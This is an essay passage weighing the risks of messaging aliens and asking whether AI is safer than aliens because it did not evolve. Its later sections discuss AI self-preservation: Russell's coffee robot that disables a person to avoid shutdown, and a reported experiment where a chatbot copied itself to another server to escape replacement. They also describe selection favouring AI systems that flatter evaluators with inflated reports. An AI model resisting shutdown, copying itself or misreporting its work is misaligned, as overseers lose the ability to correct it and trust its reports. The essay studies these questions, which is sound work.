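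Brin answered that an advanced civilisation could easily send an occasional signal to every planet with signs of life, inviting a response. We have detected no such signal, so Brin thinks these civilisations are either absent or quiet for a reason that should worry us. People have also used radio and the internet to invite any aliens listening in to reply, and none have. This is some evidence that no aliens are following our media closely and waiting for an invitation, but it doesn't count against the existence of aliens who would notice only a strong signal.

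Hanson compared Vakoch's argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. One standard objection to the wager is that there could be many gods who reward different things. Similarly, some aliens might reward us for speaking first, but others might reward us for keeping quiet, or destroy us for presuming to speak. Hanson also argued that if aliens are close enough to answer within centuries, there must be thousands of others in the galaxy who are keeping quiet. If they are much further away, we will probably be extinct, or have learned most of what they could teach us, before they answer.

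Barkow also opposed transmitting, because some aliens might have evolved to hate other intelligent species. Barkow suggested that if we must send something, it should be abstract art, which would reveal little about us. But Barkow was surprised that anyone held strong opinions on a matter of informed guesswork, and thought our species faced other, much more likely dangers.

Giving up the Darwinian expectation weakens Barkow's objection most. Hanson already expected very old aliens to be neither generally friendly nor generally hostile, and Brin's main complaint is about who gets to decide. Hanson also argued for a collective decision on the grounds that if anyone may transmit, the most optimistic group will. If 50 groups own transmitters and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a message safe, there is a 92% chance that at least one sends it.

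Vakoch accepted that senders should encourage international discussion, but doubted that the United Nations would take up the subject before anyone had found extraterrestrial life. This is a fair practical point, though it leaves the people who want to transmit in charge of the discussion.

### Has Earth already given itself away?

METI's supporters often reply that aliens can already detect us, so a message adds no danger. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a civilisation could detect various signs of our technology if it had instruments like those we have now or will have soon:

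| Sign of technology | Greatest distance, in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which bounces signals off planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| City lights | 0.04 |

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) dates our first radio signals into space to roughly the 1940s, so none has travelled much more than 80 light years. A message sent today can't overtake them, so a civilisation 500 light years away will receive our early broadcasts decades before the new message. The effect of that message therefore depends on whether the civilisation notices the broadcasts.

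Our most powerful signals are easy to miss because they travel in narrow beams. According to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, the Arecibo radar's beam covered about one part in 100,000 of the sky, and the radar spent only about an hour a year in its narrow-bandwidth mode. If it had pointed at random, the chance of a given star being in the narrow-bandwidth beam at any moment would have been about one in a billion.

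Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, found that the Deep Space Network's beams covered about 15% of the sky over 20 years, mostly near the plane in which the planets orbit. An observer who saw Earth and Mars line up would have had a 77% chance of looking during a transmission. They estimate that a typical transmission is detectable from about 23 light years away. The table's figure is 65 light years because it assumes a stronger transmitter and a more sensitive telescope.

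Everyday leakage travels in many directions, but it is much fainter. In *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, Garrett (2026) describes a shift from a few powerful broadcasters to many weak transmitters, such as phones and Wi-Fi. Garrett calculates that about 1,000 hours of observation with the planned Square Kilometre Array could detect a civilisation about 330 light years away if it leaked 1,000 times as much as Earth. Because brightness falls with the square of distance, the same search would detect Earth's present leakage from only about 10 light years away.

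Airport and military radar may be the exception. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) reports a preliminary result that such radar is detectable from up to 200 light years away. But Sheikh and colleagues rank it between mobile networks and the Deep Space Network, which would put its range between 4 and 65 light years.

These distances assume listeners with technology like ours. Vakoch cites Shostak's estimate that three more centuries of progress in radio telescopes would let us detect Earth's television leakage from 500 light years away. The reply that aliens can already detect us is therefore strongest for very advanced civilisations, which are also the most able to hurt us. It is weaker for civilisations that are far away, have modest telescopes or were looking elsewhere. Brin adds that supporters of METI clearly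 expect a message to change something, and asks why they are so eager to send one if aliens can already detect us.

Hanson accepted that accidental signals matter but drew the opposite conclusion from METI's supporters. By one measure, accidental signals had reached about a million times as many possible aliens as deliberate messages had. Hanson estimated that the world spent about two billionths of its income on transmitting with the Arecibo radar, and inferred that even a one in a billion chance of the transmissions eventually leading to our destruction would make them a bad deal. But radar also helps us track asteroids that might hit Earth, so turning it off could also be dangerous. Hanson replies that we could learn the same things in other ways, at a higher cost.

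### Unknown motives and harmless motives

In *The policy implications of active SETI* (The Planetary Society, 2023), the astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra argues that we can't know in advance whether contact would be good or bad for us. In *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition* (2025), Rakić and Katić think we may be unable to perceive some minds, just as a worm can suffer the effects of human actions without perceiving humans as we perceive ourselves.

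Rakić and Katić sort alien minds by whether they are above or below us in intelligence and in morality. They see little danger from less intelligent minds and the most from minds that are more intelligent but less moral than ours. Minds superior in both respects might include us in their moral concern, or might sacrifice us to their own interests. Rakić and Katić suggest that we could have a duty to accept our own demise for the sake of our moral superiors. These categories seem hard to apply to minds we can't understand. If such beings already live around us unnoticed, as Rakić and Katić think possible, a radio message would tell them little.

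Their paper makes it clear that a mind can be beyond our understanding without being safe. The case against the Darwinian expectation mostly supports the claim that we don't know what aliens want, rather than the claim that what they want is harmless. Accepting this ignorance should make people less afraid if they felt certain that aliens were hostile, and more afraid if they felt certain that old civilisations were peaceful.

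*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a November 2026 proposal by Aleksey Borisenko, gives a reason to expect aliens to be harmless. Borisenko argues that cooperative civilisations outlast hostile ones because they can defend one another, and that plundering other stars wouldn't repay the cost of transport. Hostile civilisations would then be rare. He thinks there is almost certainly a benevolent civilisation within 100 light years, around one of about 1,000 candidate stars. To save money, it might signal with an infrared laser for only about a day every decade, which would explain why we haven't detected it.

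The near-certainty depends on civilisations spreading until they occupy at least 1% of habitable planets, and nobody knows whether they do. A defensive alliance also gives its members a reason to treat one another well, but not necessarily to welcome newcomers, as the Argentine ants show. Borisenko accepts that we couldn't physically check what such a civilisation told us. But looking for its laser wouldn't reveal anything about us, so we could search without sharing Borisenko's optimism and decide whether to reply if we found something.

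### Putting numbers on a message

The added risk of a message is the chance that it reaches someone who didn't already know of us, times the chance that they are dangerous and able to act, times the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of reaching someone new is one in a million and that the loss would be the 8 billion people alive today. The expected number of deaths is then 800 if there is a 10% chance that they are dangerous and able to act, and 80 if there is a 1% chance.

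Cutting the danger tenfold may still not justify sending the message, because few people would accept 80 expected deaths for an art project. But if the chance of reaching someone new were one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths would be below 0.001 at either level of danger, and the dispute about alien motives would hardly matter.

The possible benefits depend on the same listeners, so we can calculate them in the same way. The table compares three values for alien help, measured in lives saved, and two chances that a listener would give it:

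| Value of the help | If help is 50% likely | If help is 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million lives | 4 expected lives saved: don't send at 10% or 1% danger | 0.4 saved: don't send at 10% or 1% danger |
| 400 million lives | 200 saved: send only at 1% danger | 20 saved: don't send at 10% or 1% danger |
| 4 billion lives | 2,000 saved: send at 10% or 1% danger | 200 saved: send only at 1% danger |

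The top row matches Hanson's guess that the harm from destruction would be at least 1,000 times the benefit of information from friendly aliens. Hanson also guesses that a message is less than 100 times as likely to bring help as destruction, so the expected harm of sending one is at least ten times the expected benefit. In that row, even if help is 50% likely, sending is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 0.05%. Doubts about the Darwinian expectation are unlikely to lower anyone's estimate of the danger that much.

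Help worth 4 billion lives would have to be something like advice that saved us from a catastrophe with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Borisenko hopes for advice about dangers of this kind. The advice would have to arrive in time, though, and a reply from 50 light years away would take at least a century.

The chance of reaching someone new multiplies both the harms and the benefits, so it doesn't affect which is larger. This calculation leaves out aliens who already know of us but would act differently if we sent them a message. Vakoch hopes some of them would answer, but anyone who counts that benefit should also count the harm from any that a message might provoke.

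*Game of Active Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* models a galaxy in which some civilisations want to talk and others want to exploit us. Its solution is to transmit at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate could be extremely low, but the paper still supports active SETI because there are so many stars to try. But every message endangers the same planet, so the risks add up. If each message has a one in a billion chance of leading to our destruction, the chance for a million messages is about one in a thousand.

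We could also wait, and a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a message. If we waited 50 years to send a message to a star 100 light years away, the earliest reply would come 250 years from now instead of 200. In those 50 years, astronomers might learn whether the star has a planet with signs of life or technology. I think that knowledge is usually worth the delay, except for someone who believes we need the aliens' help soon and has good reason to think they would give it.

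## Whether AI differs from aliens because it did not evolve

Humanity can put off sending messages to other stars, but companies are already building machines that may surpass us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the arrival of such machines to a visit from aliens. In his story, as retold in Henshall's TIME profile *Stuart Russell*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

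Russell had used the idea before, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. Neither version gives the aliens a motive, and the comparison is strongest without one. Something much more capable than us may arrive within decades. We can't be sure what it will want, and preparing for it may take all the time we have, so we should start now. Gertz and Michaud make a similar case against METI that doesn't depend on aliens being hostile.

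In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell similarly argues that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, we wouldn't wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Unlike an asteroid, though, a superior intelligence could adapt to our plans. Russell thinks we could no more "just switch it off" than we could beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. Comparing AI to aliens instead of an asteroid therefore adds the ability to adapt to our plans, rather than anything about drives.

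### Four ways to be alien

People who call AI alien may mean that it is more capable than us, that it thinks in unfamiliar ways or that its aims conflict with ours. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, divide the possibilities more finely:

- **Abilities.** An AI may be able to do things that we can't, and its mixture of strengths and weaknesses may be unlike any person's.
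- **Goals.** It may have goals that its makers did not intend, though we could still describe them in ordinary words.
- **Ideas.** It may produce ideas that people were unlikely to reach, such as an odd scientific hypothesis, but could understand once they saw them.
- **Concepts.** It may rely on distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept at all.

Pierucci and colleagues are mainly interested in alien concepts. Researchers might find a pattern of activity inside a language model, measure when it occurs and change the model's behaviour by altering it, yet still be unable to say what it represents. The paper supports this possibility with a mathematical argument. We could in principle put all finite descriptions into one endless numbered list, but an idealised model with infinitely many internal states has too many possible properties for any such list, so some of them have no finite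 description. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real models use any of these properties.

Only alien goals would make an AI misaligned. A chess program can be far better than us at chess without trying to take anything we have, and a model could sort words by a distinction we lack and still do exactly what we ask. Two villages that understand each other perfectly may still fight over a well. Unfamiliar concepts could make a conflict harder to notice, though, because people who monitor AI for safety look for things they can name, such as deception or power seeking.

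Russell's message therefore can't show that AI will oppose us, and he doesn't use it for that. Anyone who argues that AI's aims will conflict with ours has to explain where those aims would come from. People usually explain aliens' aims as a product of evolution.

### Horns, elephants and orangutans

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that this answer isn't available for AI. Their 2019 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

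1. Intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. It only helps an agent achieve goals that come from somewhere else.
2. In animals, those goals come from natural selection, which produced a survival instinct and, in some species, a drive for dominance.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI has no wish to survive or dominate, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals we give it.

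Zador and LeCun support the first premise with examples of intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They say humans naturally connect intelligence with dominance because our ancestors used intelligence to gain status.

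The animals are good evidence that a species can be intelligent without wishing to dominate. Like bonobos, they are also evidence against expecting aliens to be domineering, because they evolved by natural selection, as we did.

But the conclusion requires evolution to be the only possible source of a wish to dominate, and studying animals can't establish that. Every animal on Earth evolved, so comparing them can't show what an unevolved mind would want. By the same reasoning, someone in 1850 who had seen birds, bats and insects fly could have argued that a machine would never fly, because flight comes from evolution.

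### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an online argument about the article between Russell, Zador and LeCun. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the chance of being switched off is 1%. If the robot leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time, and if it presses the button, it always does. Only the coffee earns a reward, so the robot presses the button, even though it has no hatred, fear or survival instinct.

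LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended goal and no safeguards. They could include a penalty for harming people. If delivering the coffee is worth 1, disabling the person carries a penalty of *h*, and the chance of being switched off is *p*, then pressing the button to disable the person is worth 1 − *h* and leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p*. The robot presses the button only if *h* is smaller than *p*. With no penalty, even a tiny *p* is enough to make it press the button. With a penalty of 0.5, it leaves the person alone unless a shutdown is more likely than not.

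A large penalty would solve this version of the problem, but the robot might then lock the person out of the kitchen, which the penalty doesn't cover. Zador offered a similar example in the robot's defence, saying that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid.

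LeCun also argued that a subgoal such as staying switched on influences behavior much less than a built-in drive does, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. The comparison isn't very informative, because an orangutan looking for fruit has little to gain by ruling other orangutans, whereas a machine with a more ambitious goal might gain a lot from controlling people. LeCun's observation that the robot has no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee is stronger, but it applies only to goals that a machine can finish.

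By this point, the case for safety depended mostly on careful design. LeCun said that engineers could change a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with people, and could build other machines to police any that went wrong. These may be good reasons for optimism, but they would apply equally to an evolved machine whose goals we could edit as easily. As an example of designers correcting mistakes, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped optimising for clicks. Russell took the same example as proof that a company had already given a powerful system the wrong objective.

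The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who facilitated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. If failure meant the death of all 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean 8 million expected deaths. But the coffee robot example shows only that dangerous behaviour is possible without evolved drives, and *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* criticises both sides for not asking how probable such behaviour is.

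### Values that start with staying alive

Zador and LeCun don't explain why an unevolved machine couldn't get dangerous motives in some other way. Heylighen (2026) tries to explain this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* by asking why anything has values at all.

His answer begins with autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts from materials it takes in, and dies if this process stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for the organism, in a way that a drought isn't bad for a river. Natural selection has also given organisms quick rules, such as spitting out bitter berries, that screen out some harmful behavior before it kills them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these rules vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection.

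Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the thorn bush altogether. Humans can also choose long-term goals for themselves. Heylighen thinks even our most abstract values, such as beauty and fairness, developed from these earlier selectors, which is partly why they are so hard to write down for a machine.

Language models differ at every stage of this account. A model produces answers but does not produce its own parts. If a data centre lost power, the model would stop without trying to restore it, because keeping the machines running is the staff's job. Its goals come from users' prompts. People also keep the models they find useful, so Heylighen expects AI to become submissive rather than domineering. He thinks this creates another danger, because a chatbot that flatters its users may encourage their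 delusions.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports a similar view from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. For an AI to care about surviving, he says, it would need a body whose parts depended on one another and could fail. He imagines a robot that loses skills when it doesn't practise them but overheats when it does. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until the next day. Di Paolo used to ask students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars.

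The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the same magazine that any agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Di Paolo, who describes a felt need, something like thirst. An agent could protect itself for the reason Hinton gives without feeling any such need.

Heylighen's account explains well why current models don't seem to get hungry or fear death. It is less convincing as an account of all the ways a system could come to act against us. If values require self-maintenance by definition, AI has none, but it may still have what Heylighen calls acquired preferences. A system with strong, harmful acquired preferences could do the same damage as one with values of its own.

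### Too many possibilities to consider

Heylighen accepts that an AI might pursue harmful subgoals while trying to do what a user asked, so he also needs a reply to instrumental convergence. He bases it on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possible events matter to a decision.

If a chess game has about 60 turns with 30 moves available at each, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10^2000 forms. No computer could check them all. In the real world, a machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and burrowing rodents as well as humans. It would also have to account for how its plans interact, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites creates a rust problem.

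Heylighen argues that a mind can act sensibly in a world with so many possibilities only if it ignores nearly everything, and that its values determine what it ignores. Organisms have many competing values, which restrain one another. Language models learned their values from human writing. A machine with one overriding goal would lack this guidance and get lost among the possibilities. He concludes that, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence can't be separated from values, and that a machine whose overriding goal was to make paperclips would never become capable enough to exterminate us.

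The argument succeeds against an agent that tries to find the perfect plan, so it is a useful warning about the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which assume agents that always choose optimally. But an agent can be dangerous without a perfect plan. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without examining 10^88 sequences, and their only goal is to win. AlphaGo learned which moves deserve attention, so it does have a sense of relevance, but that sense includes nothing about human welfare.

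Heylighen can reply that chess and Go are closed worlds with fixed rules, and that a machine acting in society would need a much broader sense of what matters. This seems right, but an agent can know what matters to people without caring about them, as successful con artists do. An agent can also be a threat without removing every obstacle. Farmers exterminated wolves across large parts of Europe without first working out everything that could harm their sheep.

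### Drives and assignments

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the debate goes wrong because we use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have bundles of lasting drives that they can't easily give up, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. When people hear that an AI has goals, they picture something like the first kind, which makes it easy to imagine the AI being selfish and aggressive.

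Boudry uses deception as an example. A moth whose wing markings fool predators does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the markings spread because the trick works. When a language model misleads someone, Boudry says, its future does not depend on whether the trick works, so it only appears to deceive. He compares this to a chatbot professing undying love, but grants that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

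The difference may not matter much to the person who gets the misleading answer, but it matters more for predicting what a system will do. If the system deceives people to serve a lasting interest of its own, we should expect it to do so whenever that interest is at stake, whereas if it is only imitating deceptive people, its behaviour may vary with the prompt. Boudry is right that misleading answers alone don't show which of these is happening.

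His distinction combines where a goal came from with how much it covers, but the first doesn't determine the second. The machine that has to measure a star's brightness for 500 years got its goal from a designer, yet that goal is long-term and could justify a wide range of actions. Evolved drives can also be very limited, like a moth's attraction to light.

Hinton has publicised an experiment in which a chatbot copied itself to another server after researchers told it that they were going to replace it. He presented this as a sign that such systems want to survive. According to Quanta Magazine, the transcripts show that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also supplied an email explaining that its replacement would not share this goal, and how the chatbot might copy itself.

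This is poor evidence of a survival instinct, and it fits Boudry's claim that AI systems pursue what people tell them to pursue. But it shows that a person can give an AI an overriding, long-term goal in a few sentences, and that the AI may then act to preserve itself. The magazine's essay concludes that we needn't fear an AI developing a will to live and tricking us to avoid shutdown, unless we tell it to. That exception is large because anyone with access to such a system can write the instructions.

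Boudry's other reassurance is that AI systems do nothing until somebody asks. One reader of his essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals and that the length of the tasks they can complete is growing quickly. Boudry also cites Drexler, who points out that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop. Such a product may contain nothing that lasts long enough to have ambitions. Drexler's point is probably a better reason for confidence than the absence of evolution, but it holds only as long as companies build their systems this way.

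### Motives learned from human text

Even if dangerous motives could originate only through evolution, AI might get them from us. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text written by people, whose motives did evolve. This is less direct than copying a brain, but it could have a similar result.

Heylighen considers this inheritance mostly good. Because authors usually condemn murder and theft, a model that continues a text plausibly will tend to continue it ethically. He says there is zero chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will propose human flesh as a raw material. He also notes that newer models are better at moral reasoning.

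But people also write about revenge, conquest and betrayal. A model that couldn't continue a villain's speech or a history of the Roman emperors would be a poor predictor of human writing. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He relies on further safeguards to prevent this, which implies that learning from human text isn't enough to rule it out.

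Pierucci and colleagues describe two hypotheses about what goes on inside a model, which differ on how much of human nature it takes on. On the first, training on text teaches the model to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. The assistant's goals and habits would then be roughly human in kind, even if training went wrong and some of them were bad. On the second, known as the Shoggoth view, the underlying model is itself an agent that only plays the assistant, and its own goals could be unlike anything human.

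Under either hypothesis, it doesn't matter much that a language model never evolved. If the first is right, the model may be much closer to us in motivation than any alien would be. If the second is right, it may be stranger than an alien that at least eats, ages and fears injury.

### What aliens might have that AI lacks

Not having evolved could even make AI worse than aliens. A species with radio telescopes has probably had to cooperate for a long time, and its members may feel something like loyalty, a sense of fairness or affection for their young. A machine built from scratch might have no such feelings for us to appeal to. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) argues that an AI could have far less humanlike motives than a "green scaly space alien".

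Needs like ours would also make an alien easier to bargain with. One that can be hurt has a reason to avoid a fight, and one that gets hungry might trade for food. It might be harder to find anything to offer a machine that was indifferent to being destroyed and whose only goal was to complete a task.

Still, a species that shares our needs isn't necessarily safe for us. Bears and chimpanzees eat, feel pain and look after their young, but they sometimes kill people. Social species can be ruthless towards outsiders, as Argentine ants are. A machine without loyalty might also regard no one as an enemy, and one that didn't mind being destroyed would not act out of fear of us. Lacking evolved instincts could make AI either better or worse, as with machine aliens.

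The difference between evolved aliens and unevolved AI may be smaller than it looks. *Analysis of key AI analogies* predicts that technologically mature aliens will be digital beings, as Naudé does. Such aliens might be as far removed from natural selection as our own machines are. If so, anyone who finds AI reassuring because it didn't evolve should find these aliens somewhat reassuring too, and evolution can't be the whole reason for fearing them.

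### Who gets to shape whom

A better reason to treat AI differently from aliens is that people make it. Kind (2025), in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, calls the analogy flawed because humans can influence AI in ways they could never influence an alien civilisation. If aliens exist, their motives formed without our influence, and we can decide little beyond whether to attract their attention. But people decide whether to build AI, what to train it on, how to test it and what to let it control.

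Kind still finds it useful to ask what would be frightening about an alien arrival, and lists dangers based partly on how humans have treated other species. Many require no malice, such as the destruction of our habitat for resources, or deaths caused by misunderstanding or indifference. These could also apply to AI, though others, such as alien germs, could not. Kind considers most of these dangers unlikely even in a real invasion.

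The power to shape AI helps only if we use it well. Boudry compares AI to domesticated animals and notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He accepts that AI developers may increasingly do likewise, selecting for behaviour they like without understanding what produces it. This worked tolerably with dogs partly because a badly bred dog can do only limited damage. Russell argues that the usual way of building AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it, is itself the problem, because nobody can specify the objective completely.

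Our influence over AI is therefore a reason to reject fatalism, but it doesn't contradict Russell's thought experiment. Ignoring the visitors' email would be an even worse mistake if we could change their character before they arrived.

### Four possible sources of danger

Whether AI's lack of evolution makes it safer depends on what creates dangerous motives. Evolution might create them by giving a species hostile drives, and capable planning might create them by giving an agent with ambitious goals a reason to take resources or resist control. The table shows what follows if only evolution creates dangerous motives, if only planning does, if either can do so alone, or if neither does. It assumes that both the aliens and the AI can plan, but that only the aliens evolved.

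| What creates dangerous motives | Evolved aliens | AI that did not evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Only evolution | Dangerous if their drives are hostile and have lasted | No dangerous motives, unless it copies ours or starts to evolve |
| Only capable planning | Dangerous if they have ambitious goals that conflict with our interests | Dangerous under the same condition |
| Both | Dangerous for either reason | Dangerous if it has ambitious goals that conflict with our interests |
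| Neither | Dangerous only through accidents or some other source of motives | Dangerous only through accidents, misuse or some other source of motives |

Zador and LeCun's argument is strongest if only evolution creates dangerous motives, because AI's different origin is then a real advantage. That advantage could be lost if AI agents copy themselves, since Heylighen thinks such agents could evolve values that conflict with ours. If planning alone can create dangerous motives, an AI that did not evolve could still have them, and we should look at how ambitious its goals are and what limits them.

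Zador and LeCun argue that AI is less of a threat because it did not evolve. This assumes that evolution makes minds dangerous, so doubts about whether it would make aliens dangerous weaken their argument. If natural selection often produces peaceful minds, the fact that AI did not evolve is less reassuring.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that only evolution produces dangerous motives, a 20% chance that only capable planning does, a 30% chance that both do, and a 20% chance that neither does. They should then think there is an 80% chance that aliens have at least one of these sources of dangerous motives, and a 50% chance that AI does. If they read about elephants and bonobos and decide that evolution isn't a source, only "capable planning" and "neither" remain, and these are equally likely. The figure for aliens falls to 50%, while the figure for AI stays at 50%.

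The figure for AI stays the same because, with these numbers, whether planning is dangerous doesn't depend on whether evolution is dangerous. The figure also leaves out motives that an AI might learn from human writing. Doubts about aliens wouldn't remove the risk from those motives either, since we already know that humans can be ambitious and cruel.

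## Whether AI systems are evolving or acquiring drives of their own

Zador and LeCun find AI reassuring because it did not evolve, but that reasoning holds only as long as AI is not subject to natural selection. In a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it will be.

### Variation, copying and unequal success

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out Hendrycks's argument before criticising it. Hendrycks argues that AI will evolve because it meets the three conditions for natural selection. Many different AI systems exist, developers copy features of existing systems into new ones, and those features partly determine which systems spread and which disappear. He adds that AI may evolve very fast, because computers copy and modify programs much more quickly than animals reproduce.

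Hendrycks expects evolution to make AI systems selfish. In nature, organisms that look after themselves usually leave more descendants, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or trade favours. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances would hold for AI systems much more capable than humans. He thinks companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

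Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created the three conditions on purpose. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. For comparison, a third set of runs had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

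| Rule | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that wrote 160 lasted until the 17th. Prompts with lines such as "You are a silent calculator" took over, and in eight of the ten runs every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Accuracy collapsed, although the market didn't charge for it, because the model is bad at long multiplication when it can't write out its working. The agents could not have planned any of this, because they never learned the rules of the market or whether their answers were right.

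In the comparison runs, accuracy seemed to rise even under random replacement, perhaps because the model that reworded the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. That rise could have been chance, but selection may explain only part of the other market's improvement from 37% to 94%.

So AI agents can undergo natural selection, and about 50 replacements per run were enough to change the token market's population completely. Selection there produced as-if purpose. The silent calculators look designed to save money, but nothing in them represents money, just as nothing in a bacterium represents sugar.

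### Dogs, airlines and flattering reports

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. They deny that AI systems will therefore become selfish, because populations can be Darwinian to different degrees and AI is a marginal case. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers often replace a whole design instead of changing it slightly. Most importantly, people choose which systems to copy with some purpose in mind.

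Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave unequal numbers of puppies, so they meet all three conditions. But breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds became meek. Fighting dogs became aggressive because their breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army that bred AI weapons for lethality would also be domesticating them.

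Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the airline. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well. The buyer of an AI system also might not notice that it was misleading them, whereas everyone can see that a plane has crashed.

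An AI that understood how its breeders choose might hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply holds for an AI that schemes, but selection can favour deceptive behaviour without any scheming.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. Harris calls this allocation the AI's fitness. Fitness need not rise over time, because an AI might design worse successors. But Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of unchanged copies, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. If fooling human evaluators adds to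 fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

For example, suppose one system does work worth 80 points and reports it honestly. Another does work worth 75, but describes it so flatteringly that reviewers add 10. If reviewers hand out computing power in proportion to the scores, the ratio of flattering to honest systems grows by a factor of 85/80 each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, the flattering type makes up half after about 76 generations. This can happen even if no reviewer wants deception and the first flattering system had no motive to deceive.

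Harris suggests tying reproduction to objective performance instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for flattery, but an objective measure is safe only if it measures what people want. The token market was also objective, and it produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve may soon arrive. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world confined to its own simulated environment,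 where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs appeared, then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for them.

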